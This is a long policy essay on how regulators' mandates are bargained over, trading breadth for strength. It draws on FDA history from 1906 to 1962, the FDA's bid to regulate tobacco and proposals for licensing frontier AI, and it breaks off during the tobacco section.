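# Broad or narrow authority: what regulators give up to gain power over an industry, and the case of frontier AI

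## What a regulator's mandate contains and how it is bargained over

A regulator is a public body that makes or enforces binding rules for private conduct, usually in one field such as medicines, banks, chemicals or aircraft. Its mandate is the set of powers the law gives it, nearly always through a statute. The mandate defines whom the regulator covers, which harms it may address, what it may do about them and on what conditions. Legislators write mandates, but the companies to be regulated influence what they write. These companies lobby and fund campaigns, they know the technology better than the legislators do, and they can often find someone to block a bill they oppose.

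Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general AI models, is trained by a small number of very rich companies (frontier developers). A government that now wants authority over them has to decide how much to ask for. It could seek a regulator for every use of AI and every kind of harm, including bias in hiring software, or a regulator that covers only a handful of developers and the risk of catastrophe. One intuition is that only the narrower request has a chance, so a regulator gets real power over a strong industry by giving up breadth. This intuition can be tested because legislators faced much the same choice with medicines, tobacco, chemicals and finance, and they did not all make the same choice.

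### Where authority comes from

The most durable source of authority is a new statute. An agency can also reinterpret an old statute, as the US Food and Drug Administration did in the 1990s when it claimed that existing law on drugs and medical devices covered cigarettes. Companies can also agree to oversight voluntarily, but then the agency has only the authority they continue to grant it.

Acting without a new statute is quicker but much less secure. A court can strike down a new reading of an existing one, the next administration can drop it, and a company can withdraw a promise if it becomes expensive. In *The Environmental Protection Agency's Role in U.S. Climate Policy*, Freeman (2020) concluded from fifty years of climate policy that executive agencies cannot lead on new problems "without solid legal authority and strong political support", and used this to explain why federal climate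 policy has moved in such small steps. Agencies depend on Congress for both their authority and their money.

To become a statute, a US federal bill must pass both chambers of Congress and then get either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto. A committee chair can also block a bill by declining to schedule it, and forty-one senators can keep most bills from a final vote. Each of these is a veto holder, a person or body whose refusal stops the bill. An industry can stop a bill by persuading just one veto holder, while the bill's supporters have to win at every stage.

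### The terms on the table

*Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) splits a law's scope into what it regulates, whom, where and when. Legislators can bargain over all of these. They can limit which firms are covered by using a threshold (revenue, number of customers, or the computation used to train a model) or a carve-out, which exempts a named industry, product or power. They can also limit which harms an agency may act on, for example by including explosions but not pollution, or mass casualties but not discrimination.

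Some narrowing, though, is just competent drafting. Schuett calls a definition over-inclusive when it covers cases that need no regulation and under-inclusive when it misses cases that do. Definitions of AI have both faults. If the law defines AI as a system that achieves goals in the world, it covers game-playing programs but excludes a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians, because that car fails at its goal. Schuett would drop the term "AI" from the scope of such laws and name the technical approaches, applications and capabilities that cause the risk. In the European Union, a principle of proportionality also forbids legislation that goes further than its objectives require. When a bill shrinks between its introduction and its signing, it can therefore be hard for outsiders to tell which cuts were concessions to opponents and which corrected mistakes.

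A mandate also sets out the agency's powers. The mildest is ordering a company to publish a document. Stronger powers let the agency inspect, fine, or order changes to a product, and the strongest lets it keep the product off the market. Rulemaking authority, the power to issue binding rules that fill in a statute, matters in a field that changes quickly because an agency without it has to enforce the text as the legislature left it. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares general principles ("systems should be safe and secure") with specific rules for frontier AI. Specific rules give companies certainty and are easier and cheaper to enforce, but they adapt less well than principles, go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. The chapter recommends starting mostly with principles, under close oversight, and moving towards rules as knowledge improves.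 That sequence is awkward if the legislature withholds rulemaking authority, since every later step would need another bill.

Outsiders tend to overlook the burden of proof. An agency that must show a product is dangerous before it acts works very differently from one that can wait for the company to show the product is safe, even if the two have identical powers on paper. The statute may also settle how closely judges check the agency's reasons, who may sue, and whether a rule takes effect during the lawsuit. An agency that depends on a yearly appropriation must ask for money each year from legislators who may have voted against its existence, while one funded by fees or other income of its own would not. A legislature can also give the whole mandate an expiry date, so that the bargaining starts again in five or ten years.

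Preemption, the last of the terms, is the displacement of state law by federal law. Floor preemption displaces only state laws weaker than the federal one. ChangeLab Solutions gives the example of the Clean Water Act, under which states may not set laxer pollution standards than the federal government but may set stricter ones, and have done so. Under ceiling preemption, a state may not go beyond the federal rule. Congress could also displace state law and put nothing in its place. Preemption is unusual among the terms because it lets a regulator's supporters offer the industry a benefit, while the other concessions only reduce the bill's burden. This is why it is central to the dispute over a federal AI law.

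These terms can be sorted by whether they affect a mandate's breadth or its strength. Breadth is how many firms, products and kinds of harm the mandate covers, and strength is what the regulator may do to the firms it covers. A regulator that may ask every software seller in the country for a yearly safety statement, and do nothing else, has a broad and weak mandate. One that may forbid the release of a model, but only by five companies and only over a risk of mass casualties, has a narrow and strong mandate. Burden of proof, court review and funding mostly affect strength, because they determine how much of its written power an agency can use. Federal preemption takes authority from the states, so a full account of what a federal regulator gained has to subtract what the states lost.

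### The bargain as arithmetic

The standard formal treatment of take-it-or-leave-it bargaining in politics is Romer and Rosenthal's *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978), a study of local spending votes. A school superintendent or highway department proposes a budget, which voters can only accept or reject. If they reject it, the law prescribes a fallback, such as last year's budget or nothing at all. Romer and Rosenthal showed that whoever controls the proposal (the agenda setter) can push spending well above the level the median voter wants, as long as a majority still prefers the proposal to the fallback. The usual theory had predicted that majority voting would deliver the median voter's preferred level. The setter can threaten voters with the fallback, and "the worse the status quo, the greater this threat".

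In their example, voters will approve only a modest replacement for a decent old bridge but an extravagant one for a terrible bridge. On ordinary cost-benefit reasoning, the best size for the new bridge doesn't depend on the condition of the old one.

The model applies to a regulator if the sponsor of a bill replaces the superintendent, a veto holder replaces the voters, and the breadth of the mandate replaces the budget. To illustrate the mechanism with invented numbers, suppose breadth runs from 0 (no regulator) to 10 (every firm and every harm), the sponsor wants 7, and the veto holder wants 1. Romer and Rosenthal assume only single-peaked preferences, meaning that each step away from a person's favourite point is worse than the last. The arithmetic here requires the stronger assumption that the veto holder dislikes a law one unit too broad exactly as much as a law one unit too narrow.

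If there is no existing law, the fallback is 0. Without a bill, the veto holder ends up 1 unit from her preferred level of 1. She will therefore accept any law up to 2, which is equally far from that level. The sponsor would like 7 but, knowing her limit, proposes 2.

Now suppose each state passes its own law with a breadth of 2, and the differences between these laws add a cost of 3 for the companies whose interests the veto holder wants to protect. Without a federal law, her loss is 4, which is the distance of 1 between her preferred breadth of 1 and the states' breadth of 2, plus the cost of 3. A federal law that ends the differences removes that cost, so she will accept a breadth of up to 1 + 4 = 5. Under floor preemption, states can still add stricter rules, so the cost of 3 remains whether or not the bill passes, and she will accept a breadth of only up to 2.

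A disaster instead changes what she wants. If what she wants moves from 1 to 3 and the fallback is 0, passing no bill would leave her 3 units from what she wants, so she accepts any bill up to 3 + 3 = 6. The table also shows two combinations of the disaster and the state laws.

| Situation | Veto holder's wish | Fallback | Her loss without a federal law | Broadest law she accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
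| No state laws | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Differing state laws, which the federal law replaces | 1 | 2 | 1 + 3 = 4 | 5 |
| Differing state laws, floor preemption | 1 | 2 | 1 + 3 = 4, of which 3 remains anyway | 2 |
| Disaster, no state laws | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Disaster and differing state laws, which the federal law replaces | 3 | 2 | 1 + 3 = 4 | 7 |
| Disaster and differing state laws, floor preemption | 3 | 2 | 1 + 3 = 4, of which 3 remains anyway | 4 |

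After a disaster, if the federal law fully replaces state law, the sponsor gets all 7. Romer and Rosenthal cover this case, in which an agenda setter who can pass their preferred point proposes exactly that. In the last row, the veto holder would accept 6 after a disaster if there were no law at all, but only 4 if moderate state laws exist and will survive, because those laws already give her most of what she now wants. State laws therefore help a federal sponsor if the veto holder dislikes them, but hurt if she is satisfied with them.

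An expiry date changes the fallback in future bargaining, because the mandate lapses unless it is renewed. Romer and Rosenthal noticed that "sunset" rules, meant to trim government, could strengthen agencies, since legislators who strongly want to keep a programme will concede a lot to prevent its lapse. For a regulator, renewal favours the agency if the veto holder wants to avoid a lapse, and the industry if the veto holder would welcome one.

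The model leaves out vote trading, coalitions, repeated rounds and uncertainty, and Romer and Rosenthal warned that legislatures differ from referendums in these respects. Its assumption that only one side can make a proposal is especially strong. In the second row, suppose that the sponsor cares only about breadth. The sponsor will then accept a federal law of 2 or more and the veto holder one of 5 or less, so anything from 2 to 5 is a possible deal. Who writes the bill determines where it falls in that range, at 5 if the sponsor does and at 2 if the veto holder's side does. In a real legislature, opponents can offer amendments or a rival bill. No one knows the veto holder's true limit either, so a sponsor can overreach and end up with the fallback.

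A single line also cannot represent a trade of breadth for strength. Suppose, again only for illustration, that the veto holder will accept any bill whose breadth multiplied by its strength is at most 12. A breadth of 6 then allows a strength of 2, and cutting the breadth to 3 allows a strength of 4. This is the simplest form of the "narrow to get strong" bargain, and it treats industry as a single body with a single tolerance for regulation. In practice, narrowing a bill changes who opposes it. Companies that are no longer covered drop their opposition, while those still covered face a stronger regulator and have more reason to fight. Narrowing should therefore help most when the exempted firms were the ones holding up the bill. It should help less, and could even backfire, when the firms still covered are the politically powerful ones, which is a real possibility for a law aimed only at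 the largest AI developers.

### Why an industry might ask for regulation

Industries can also gain from regulation. Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, argued that, as a rule, industries acquire regulation and it operates mainly for their benefit. He saw rules that really burden an industry, such as heavy taxes on whiskey or playing cards, as exceptions. An industry can use the state to get subsidies, fix prices, hold back substitute products and, above all, keep out new competitors. Stigler pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed one new trunk airline since its creation in 1938, and that the number of licensed interstate trucking firms had fallen steadily while the freight they carried grew immensely.

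Stigler tested his claim about regulation on the truck weight limits that every US state had adopted by the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from the railroads. He predicted looser limits where many farmers owned trucks, where railroads ran long hauls (on which trucks competed badly), and where roads were good. For four-wheel trucks, all three predictions held, and the three factors accounted for about half of the variation between states. For six-wheel trucks, they accounted for about a quarter, and the coefficient on road quality was too imprecise to distinguish from zero (a t-value of 1.15), although Stigler calls all three significant. Even on the most favorable reading, the result describes a contest between railroads and farmers, with the road-using public in a minor role, rather than one industry controlling its regulator.

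Later writers have narrowed the thesis. An anniversary assessment in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's five core weaknesses. Bagley testified to the US Senate that the economy-wide health and safety statutes of the 1970s made it much harder to argue that industries acquire federal regulation for their own benefit. The economist Sam Peltzman accepts a less absolute version of the thesis. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), he notes that even rules that do good on balance can protect large firms, because established companies bear compliance costs far more easily than small ones.

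If big companies sometimes welcome regulation because it burdens their smaller rivals more, then exempting small firms would win over those firms but lose whatever support the large ones might have given. Stigler also observed that small firms have more weight in politics than in the market. Under the US oil import quotas of 1959, for example, the smallest refiners received 11.4 percent of their daily input and the largest 3.8 percent. This political weight may be part of why exemptions for small companies are so common.

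Companies have another reason to seek federal regulation when state rules are inconsistent and getting stricter. DeShazo and Freeman (2007), in *Timing and Form of Federal Regulation*, use the term defensive preemption for companies responding to such rules by asking Congress for one uniform standard. They take the idea from a 1985 article by Elliott, Ackerman and Millian, who traced the first significant federal air pollution laws partly to the car and soft coal industries, which both wanted federal standards that would override the states. The Air Quality Act of 1967 restricted state rules on vehicle emissions, with an exception for California. *Motor Vehicle Air Pollution*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, called this restriction misguided because it severely limited what states could do about an urgent problem. In the model above, the car makers' position is the second row of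 the table.

Johnston (2014) gives a competing account of this history in *A Positive Political Economic Theory of Environmental Federalization*. He argues that older, heavily developed states were already moving to regulate pollution and gained an advantage by imposing federal minimum standards on less developed ones. If he is right, the older states' demand for minimum standards mattered more than companies' demand for maximum ones. Both accounts could be partly true, since a federal law needs a coalition, and its members may want different things.

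DeShazo and Freeman expected such a coalition on climate change. State action had pushed industry towards Congress but left environmentalists unsatisfied, so both wanted a federal law, a convergence they called the "regulatory sweet spot". They thought US climate legislation would probably soon include a cap-and-trade system. The House passed a cap-and-trade bill in 2009, but the Senate never voted on it, which shows that an industry's wish for uniformity can help get a bill written without getting it past everyone who can block it.

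### Weakness by design, and capture

The political scientist Terry Moe argued in *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989) that nobody involved in creating a regulator is really trying to make it effective. Opponents who cannot block it can still demand a say in its design in exchange for their consent, and they ask for divided authority, slow procedures and easy access to the courts. One of Moe's cases was the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which Congress created in 1970 to protect workers. Congress gave research to a separate institute and appeals against the agency's citations to a separate commission. Supporters know that their opponents may one day run the agency, so they bind it with detailed instructions while they have the votes, and those instructions also constrain officials who share the supporters' aims.

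If Moe is right, the scope of a statute is a poor guide to what its supporters gave up. An agency can keep its full breadth and an impressive list of powers but lose most of its strength through the clauses on procedure and judicial review. Such a law would look like a counterexample to "only by narrowing" if judged by its text, but not if judged by what the agency had managed to do with it.

The characteristic danger of a narrow mandate is capture, in which the regulator serves the industry it oversees. (Stigler is credited with the idea, but Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that his article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture.") Jonathan Macey's *Organizational Design and Political Control of Administrative Agencies* (1992) traced much of the risk to an agency's original jurisdiction. A regulator with one industry hears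 mostly from that industry, recruits from it, and depends on it for information and political support. A regulator with several industries hears from companies whose interests conflict, and can play them off against each other. Stigler's railroads and truckers are a fairly good example of industries with such a conflict.

*Insulating Agencies* (Barkow, 2010) starts from the imbalance in pressure on regulators between well-organised companies and a dispersed public. Barkow finds that formal independence from the president, which lawyers usually prescribe, is not enough. She identifies five other design features that matter for resisting one-sided influence and that legal writing on independent agencies had mostly ignored. Carrigan and Poole (2015) add that independence also benefits the industry, for example through a stable environment and more durable policy. They also find that structure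 alone does not determine how a regulator performs, because where its divisions are placed and how varied its staff's professional backgrounds are can reinforce or undermine a formal design.

It is uncertain how far this theory holds. People allege capture far more often than they prove it. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, a newspaper columnist called the federal offshore drilling agency a "rubber stamp for BP", one of several such judgments quoted by the Tobin Project. Metzger (2011), in *Designing Agency Independence*, a review of Barkow's article, described claims about agency structure as "theoretical intuitions" and looked to the US financial reforms of 2010 to test them. There is also a decent argument for narrow mandates, because a regulator can become expert in a single subject but can neglect most of its subjects if it has twenty. Still, if the theory is even half right,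 narrowing a mandate causes problems later. A mandate covering only five frontier developers would be close to the single-industry design that worried Macey.

### What American statutes show

David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran's *Delegating Powers* (1999) is the best-known large test of how political disagreement shapes mandates. It draws on detailed summaries of some 250 important laws that Congress passed between the late 1940s and the early 1990s. For each law, Epstein and O'Halloran calculated the share of major provisions that gave decisions to the executive branch. They also counted how many of fourteen kinds of constraint the law contained, including time limits, spending limits, reporting duties, public hearings and appeal procedures. Their measure of discretion is the share of provisions that delegate, reduced in proportion to the number of constraints. For example, a law that delegates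 in half of its provisions and contains seven of the fourteen constraints scores 0.5 × (1 − 7/14) = 0.25.

Their main finding was that Congress gave the executive less discretion under divided government, when the president's party did not control Congress. It gave more discretion on technically complex subjects, where legislators gain most from others' expertise.

This finding supports the general idea behind the bargaining model, that a law delegates less authority when the parties to it are further apart. It is much weaker evidence that regulators can trade breadth for strength. The measure counts provisions, so it gives minor and major delegations equal weight, and it does not separate the number of firms covered from what the agency may do to them. It also tracks disagreement between Congress and the president rather than resistance from industry, which is what matters here. The sample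 includes only laws that passed, so it omits bills that failed because they would have delegated too much. If anything, the finding raises the possibility, ignored by the intuition about narrowing, that opposition may reduce both breadth and strength without any gain in exchange.

### The claim in a strong and a weak form

The strong form of the claim is that a regulator wins strong authority over a politically powerful industry only by accepting a narrow mandate. One clear counterexample would refute it. The regulator's mandate would have to cover a broad range of firms and harms, and its authority would have to be strong in practice as well as on paper, for the reasons Moe gives. The industry would also have to have been powerful enough to block the bill, since winning authority over a weak industry would not test the claim.

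The weak form of the claim is that narrowing a bill raises its odds of passing. One case cannot refute this, and a few cases cannot establish it, because estimating the odds also requires counting the narrow bills that died and the broad ones that passed. Individual histories can show the sequence of events. If a broad bill stalls, its sponsors cut the scope, and the senator or committee that had been refusing then agrees, that is decent evidence for the weak claim. Often, though, something else will have changed in the meantime. In the arithmetic above, a disaster alone raises the limit from 2 to 6 with no concession from the sponsor, and conflicting state laws raise it from 2 to 5 in exchange for preemption. A narrow bill that passes the year after a catastrophe may have passed because of the catastrophe, and a broader one might have passed too.

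## The FDA and medicines, 1906 to 1962

People who settle for a narrow mandate often hope that the legislature will expand it later. Their usual example is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which began as a government laboratory with some powers over labels and now decides whether a medicine can be sold. That change took fifty-six years and two drug disasters, and for much of that time the mandate hardly grew.

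### A law about labels

President Theodore Roosevelt signed the Food and Drugs Act on 30 June 1906. Members of Congress had introduced nearly 100 food and drug bills since 1879. According to *Part I* of the FDA's official history, disgust at the meat-packing plants that Upton Sinclair described in *The Jungle* finally led Congress to pass one.

The 1906 act barred adulterated and misbranded food and drugs from interstate trade. The Bureau of Chemistry in the Department of Agriculture, the forerunner of the FDA, could seek to have goods seized and sellers prosecuted, but only after the goods had shipped. A label could not be false or misleading "in any particular", and it had to disclose eleven dangerous ingredients, including alcohol, heroin and cocaine. Nobody needed permission to sell a medicine. The law professor Cavers pointed out in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* that the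 1906 act did not even forbid harmful drugs. A lethal drug was legal if it met its own standard of strength and its label was not false.

This mandate covered most of the food and medicine Americans consumed, but it addressed only a narrow range of harms and gave officials little power to act against them.

The US Supreme Court soon narrowed the act further. Prosecutors had charged the seller of "Dr. Johnson's Mild Combination Treatment for Cancer" with shipping medicines under labels that he knew to be false. In *United States v. Johnson* (1911), Justice Holmes held for the majority that the act covered false statements about what a drug was, possibly including its strength and purity, but not false promises about what it would cure. He based part of his argument on Congress's decision to leave misbranding to the Bureau of Chemistry, which was suited to judging ingredients but not medical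 effects. The government's lawyers had argued that Congress had considered and rejected a substitute bill that excluded curative claims. Three justices dissented.

Congress responded in 1912 with the Sherley Amendment, which outlawed curative claims that were "false and fraudulent". Prosecutors had to prove that a seller meant to cheat, so they could not convict one who believed in his remedy. The producer of Banbar, an extract of horsetail weed sold to diabetics, won an acquittal. The government spent $75,000 to get false tuberculosis claims off the label of one former horse liniment, and the effort took ten years. Between 1906 and 1933 Congress made only five changes to the act, most of them minor, which is evidence against expecting a narrow mandate to grow by itself.

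### The bill of 1933 and its cuts

In 1933 Rexford Tugwell, an assistant secretary of agriculture, got President Franklin Roosevelt's consent to a new law. He assembled a drafting group of FDA officials, department lawyers and outside advisers, including Cavers. Senator Royal Copeland of New York, a physician, introduced their bill on 12 June 1933. He later admitted that he had not read all of it beforehand. The bill would have extended regulation to cosmetics and medical devices, given the FDA control of advertising, and let the Secretary of Agriculture issue binding rules on several subjects.

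The drafters of the 1933 bill did not ask for a general licensing system, under which companies would need permission before selling. Cavers thought asking for one was politically impractical and doubted that the science was ready. So even this broad bill lacked the power that later made the FDA formidable.

The affected industries produced about ten billion dollars' worth of goods a year and had firms in every congressional district. Newspapers and magazines feared losing advertising revenue, and most ignored or attacked the bill. One magazine writer warned that people might one day need a prescription for aspirin. Cavers believed that the industries did not kill the bill outright because they depended on consumers' goodwill and because a victory would only have led to another campaign. Instead, they tried to make whatever passed as narrow as possible. Copeland introduced revised versions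 in 1934, 1935 and 1937, and the table shows what happened to some of the original provisions.

| In the 1933 bill | Main opponents | In the law of 1938 |
|---|---|---|
| FDA control of advertising | Federal Trade Commission, makers of proprietary medicines | No FDA control; the Commission kept it |
| Several quality grades for each food | Publishers, national food brands | One standard of quality per food |
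| Full formula on the label of medicines outside the official drug lists | Drug makers | Names of active ingredients, with amounts for 19 drugs |
| Label notice that a drug relieves a disease without curing it | Drug makers | No such requirement |
| Power to ban harmful cosmetic ingredients | Hair-dye makers | No such power; coal-tar hair dyes stayed legal with a printed warning |

Some of the cuts won over opponents, but Copeland also lost supporters, and the narrower bill still did not pass. The publishers' opposition fell sharply when he gave up multiple food grades in 1934. Consumers Research, the most militant consumer group, condemned the early revisions, and liberal groups who heard that the bill was "emasculated" largely withheld their help in later fights.

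Opponents also tried to limit powers the FDA already had. Under the old law it could seize a dangerous or fraudulent product in many places at once, which forced the maker to defend lawsuits all over the country. Senator Josiah Bailey of North Carolina, home of the Vick Chemical Company, proposed to allow only one seizure of a mislabelled product unless it was "imminently dangerous to health". The Senate agreed in 1935 by 44 votes to 29. Negotiators later weakened the restriction until Cavers considered it harmless.

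The FDA's biggest loss was to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which already policed false advertising as unfair competition. FTC commissioner Ewin Davis said he did not oppose Copeland's bill but insisted that the FTC keep that jurisdiction (FTC, 1935). Makers of proprietary medicines backed the FTC, which could do little to false advertisers except order them to stop. In June 1936 Copeland offered to limit the FDA to advertising that affected health, but the House refused by 190 votes to 70. Sam Rayburn, the majority leader, complained that in twenty-three years he had seen nobody lobby harder on a bill than the FTC's members. The Wheeler-Lea Act of 1938 confirmed the FTC's control and strengthened its powers somewhat. Some House members tried to add fines of up to $5,000 for false advertising, but the bill's manager consulted the FTC and reported that it opposed them.

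Cavers, who admitted his bias as a drafter, judged the final law a vast improvement on the old one. He thought the drafters had aroused lasting suspicion by introducing the bill before industry and consumer groups had seen a draft. He conceded that a milder opening bill might have led to a stronger law, but he was certain that Congress would have materially changed even a bill identical to the law it eventually passed. If he was right, a sponsor who opens with a narrow bill may end up with an even narrower law.

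### The Elixir deaths and review before sale

In the autumn of 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee sold Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid form of the new drug sulfanilamide dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze. The company had checked it only for appearance, flavour and fragrance. Cavers put the deaths at 73 or more, perhaps over 90, while *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*, published later in The Scientist, gives 71 adults and 34 children. FDA staff tracked down nearly all of the 240 gallons, but their only legal ground was that an "elixir" must contain alcohol and this one did not.

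Copeland and Representative Virgil Chapman each wrote a bill to close the gap, and Congress added Chapman's to the pending food and drug bill. The maker of a new drug now had to submit its safety tests, ingredients, manufacturing methods and proposed labels. It could sell the drug 60 days after filing unless the Secretary of Agriculture refused the application or extended the review, which could last at most 180 days from filing. The Secretary could refuse if the tests showed the drug was dangerous, but also if they were inadequate or left too little information to judge its safety, so the burden of proof was now on the company. Copeland's version of this clause passed the Senate without debate.

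Roosevelt signed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938. According to the FDA's *Part II*, the act also brought cosmetics and medical devices under the agency's control, formally authorised factory inspections and let the agency seek injunctions.

The same history credits the public outcry with pushing the whole bill through Congress. Ballentine (1981), in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, gives the deaths a smaller role, arguing that most of the disputes were over by 1937 and that the disaster sped up a bill that had stalled in Congress. Cavers saw little reason at any stage to doubt that some law would pass, and he traced only the new-drug clause directly to the deaths. The order of events fits his account better. About five months after the poisonings, Congress confirmed the FTC's control over drug advertising. In June 1938 the House approved a clause that would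 have let any of more than 80 district courts block a regulation nationwide. Apple growers wanted the clause because they feared limits on poisonous spray residues. Agriculture Secretary Henry Wallace said he would rather keep the old law than accept it, and House and Senate negotiators softened it. The disaster led to a strong power over new drugs, where the old law had visibly failed, but it seems to have changed little else in the bill.

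### Thalidomide and proof that drugs work

After 1938 a company had to show only that a new drug was safe, and the drug could go on sale if the FDA did nothing. Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee, who had been investigating drug prices since 1959, introduced a bill in 1961 to make companies prove that their drugs were effective and to limit drug patents. The Senate Judiciary Committee removed the patent limits.

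In July 1962, the American public learned that the country had narrowly avoided the sale of thalidomide, a sedative that had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had repeatedly asked the US manufacturer for better evidence of safety and never let the application take effect. Some American women received the drug anyway, in what the company called clinical trials. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing AI models that opens with this history, puts the number of affected births in the United States at 17.

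The Kefauver-Harris Amendments became law that October. Companies now had to supply substantial evidence, from well-controlled studies, that a drug did what they claimed. A drug could also no longer go on sale just because the FDA had failed to object in time. This procedural change was more important than the longer review period of 180 days that *Certified Safe* emphasises, because the 1938 law had already allowed extensions to that length. Congress also moved authority over prescription-drug advertising from the FTC to the FDA, so the agency recovered part of its 1938 loss.

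Congress dropped Kefauver's proposed limits on drug patents and greatly strengthened drug review, which looks like a trade of breadth for strength. But news of the thalidomide disaster came between the cut and the final vote, so it is hard to know whether the cut alone would have been enough to get the stronger review passed.

### Disasters or the agency

Thalidomide was unsafe, and Kelsey had kept it off the American market under the 1938 law, so the episode did not obviously call for proof that drugs work. That requirement was ready to adopt because Kefauver had already put it in a bill. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, in *Reputation and Power* (2010), adds that FDA reviewers had begun weighing efficacy in their safety decisions during the 1950s. He traces the agency's power to its reputation among doctors, scientists, politicians and the companies it regulated. On this account,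 a disaster gives an agency a chance to gain power, and what it gains depends on its reputation and the ideas it has ready.

The events of the 1930s partly support Carpenter's account. FDA officials helped draft the 1933 bill and built an exhibition, nicknamed the "Chamber of Horrors", of dangerous products that the old law allowed. It included an eyelash dye that had blinded a woman and a radium tonic that killed its users. Yet four years of the agency's expertise and publicity did not get the bill passed. Both expansions of drug review followed a disaster, and the FDA was already experienced each time, so the effects of the disasters and the agency cannot be fully separated. Most plausibly, the disasters largely determined when Congress acted, while officials and their congressional allies shaped much of the laws' content.

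The FDA is a weak precedent for a narrow AI law. It started with authority over a vast range of products, and most of what it gained by 1962 was stronger powers, especially over new drugs. A law covering five AI developers would have to broaden its coverage. Selection bias weakens the precedent further, since people cite the FDA because its mandate grew and rarely cite agencies whose mandates stayed small.

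Congress can also take authority back. The Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994 treated vitamins, herbs and similar products generally as foods, so companies could sell them without proving safety or efficacy to the FDA. To remove a supplement from the market as unsafe, the government has to prove in court that it is unsafe, and the judge decides without deferring to the agency. Manufacturers may claim that a product supports some function of the body if the label adds that the FDA has not evaluated the claim. The industry had campaigned for the law alongside customers who feared losing their vitamins, much as drug makers in 1933 had invoked a right to "self-medication". The FDA did not ban a supplement ingredient under the law until 2004, when it banned the stimulant ephedra.

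### Proposals for an "FDA for AI"

In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that he would "form a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". *Certified Safe* set out such a system in August 2024. It used Elixir Sulfanilamide as a warning and took most of its procedure from aircraft certification. A company would need authorisation before training a model above a large computation threshold. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release and the company would plan an experiment to test each one. Release would depend on the results. *Certified Safe* argues that this is feasible because few companies can afford such models and they develop them in similar ways. It concedes that nobody could yet write a complete list of requirements or design reliable experiments for all of them, and that a company might use an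 unapproved model internally.

*Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), published the same month by the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, took no position on whether to create a new agency. Its main lesson came from the FDA's control over market entry. Large technology companies treat fines as a routine cost, but a company that cannot sell without approval has a strong reason to produce evidence. Drug review also added to public knowledge of how medicines work. The institute wanted AI developers to demonstrate benefits as well as safety.

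The institute thought FDA-style review suited particular applications better than general-purpose models, because a regulator can test a medicine against a named disease, whereas the possible harms of a model with countless uses are hard to list in advance. It suggested financial regulation as a guide for the general-purpose models. It was also unsure which companies belong to the AI industry, since a supermarket chain that builds its own software might count as an AI company. Finally, it warned about funding. By one 2022 estimate, fees from the companies under review paid for 65 percent of the FDA's work, under terms the agency negotiates with them.

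In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Carson Ezell argued that approval regulation, if applied simplistically, would suit frontier AI poorly because the product is hard to define, the harms are deeply uncertain and could spread from one system to another, and many parties help build and deploy a model. They recommended learning first from other forms of regulation and from better testing. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, whom the AI Now Institute quotes, rejected licensing altogether, arguing that it would lead to "technological stagnation".

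Courts would also defer less to a new agency than they did to the FDA for much of its later history. In *Loper Bright* (June 2024), the Supreme Court ended deference to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The AI Now Institute therefore advised legislators to give any AI regulator express authority to interpret its statute and fill in the details. Without such a clause, an agency that begins with a narrow law will find it harder to apply that law to new problems and will have to go back to Congress more often.

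## The FDA and tobacco, 1994 to today

Congress gave the FDA its powers over medicines one statute at a time. In the 1990s the FDA tried to regulate cigarettes under the existing 1938 drug law, but lost in the Supreme Court. Congress granted it authority over tobacco in 2009, in a law that the largest cigarette company supported and had helped to shape.

### Nicotine as a drug

For most of the twentieth century the FDA said that cigarettes were outside its jurisdiction unless the seller claimed they had some medical benefit. But the 1938 act also defined a drug as any article other than food "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body". A coalition of health groups petitioned the agency to regulate tobacco. In 1994 the FDA's commissioner, David Kessler, replied that cigarettes might meet this definition, because some evidence suggested that manufacturers intended people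 to buy them to satisfy an addiction to nicotine.

Gilhooley (2002), a law professor who had once worked in the FDA's legal office, writes in *Tobacco Unregulated*, a review of Kessler's memoir, that Kessler expected his letter to force Congress either to back the agency or to stop it. Instead, Representative Henry Waxman called a prompt hearing at which the FDA would have to present a case it had not yet built.

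The FDA had difficulty showing that cigarettes were "intended" to affect the body, because regulators normally prove intent from a seller's own claims, and cigarette companies no longer made any about the body. An appeals court had suggested in 1980 that consumers' behaviour might be enough, but only if they used the product almost exclusively for its drug effects. Kessler hired investigators with FBI and Secret Service experience, who found that companies controlled nicotine levels by blending different tobaccos. The lowest-tar cigarette, a Merit, had a nicotine-to-tar ratio of 1 to 10, although industry representatives maintained that the ratio was fixed at 1 to 15. A Brown & Williamson handbook explained that ammonia released more nicotine, and the company's general counsel had described its business in a 1963 memorandum as selling "an addictive drug".

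The FDA reasoned that nicotine was a drug because it acted on the brain and the companies intended it to, and that a cigarette was a device for delivering it. The agency therefore considered the two together a "combination product", which it believed it could regulate under its rules for either drugs or devices. It chose the device rules because they were more flexible. One clause allowed it to restrict the sale, distribution or use of a device if there could not otherwise be "reasonable assurance of its safety and effectiveness".

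### A narrow rule on a broad claim

The agency proposed its rule in August 1995 and issued the final version a year later, after receiving more than 700,000 comments, the most in its history. Shops could not sell cigarettes or smokeless tobacco to anyone under 18 and had to check photo identification for buyers under 27. The rule also banned free samples and packs of fewer than 20 cigarettes, and allowed vending machines only in places closed to minors. Print advertisements had to be plain black text unless almost all of a publication's readers were adults. Companies could not put up billboards within 1,000 feet of a school or playground, sponsor sports events under a cigarette brand or give away branded T-shirts.

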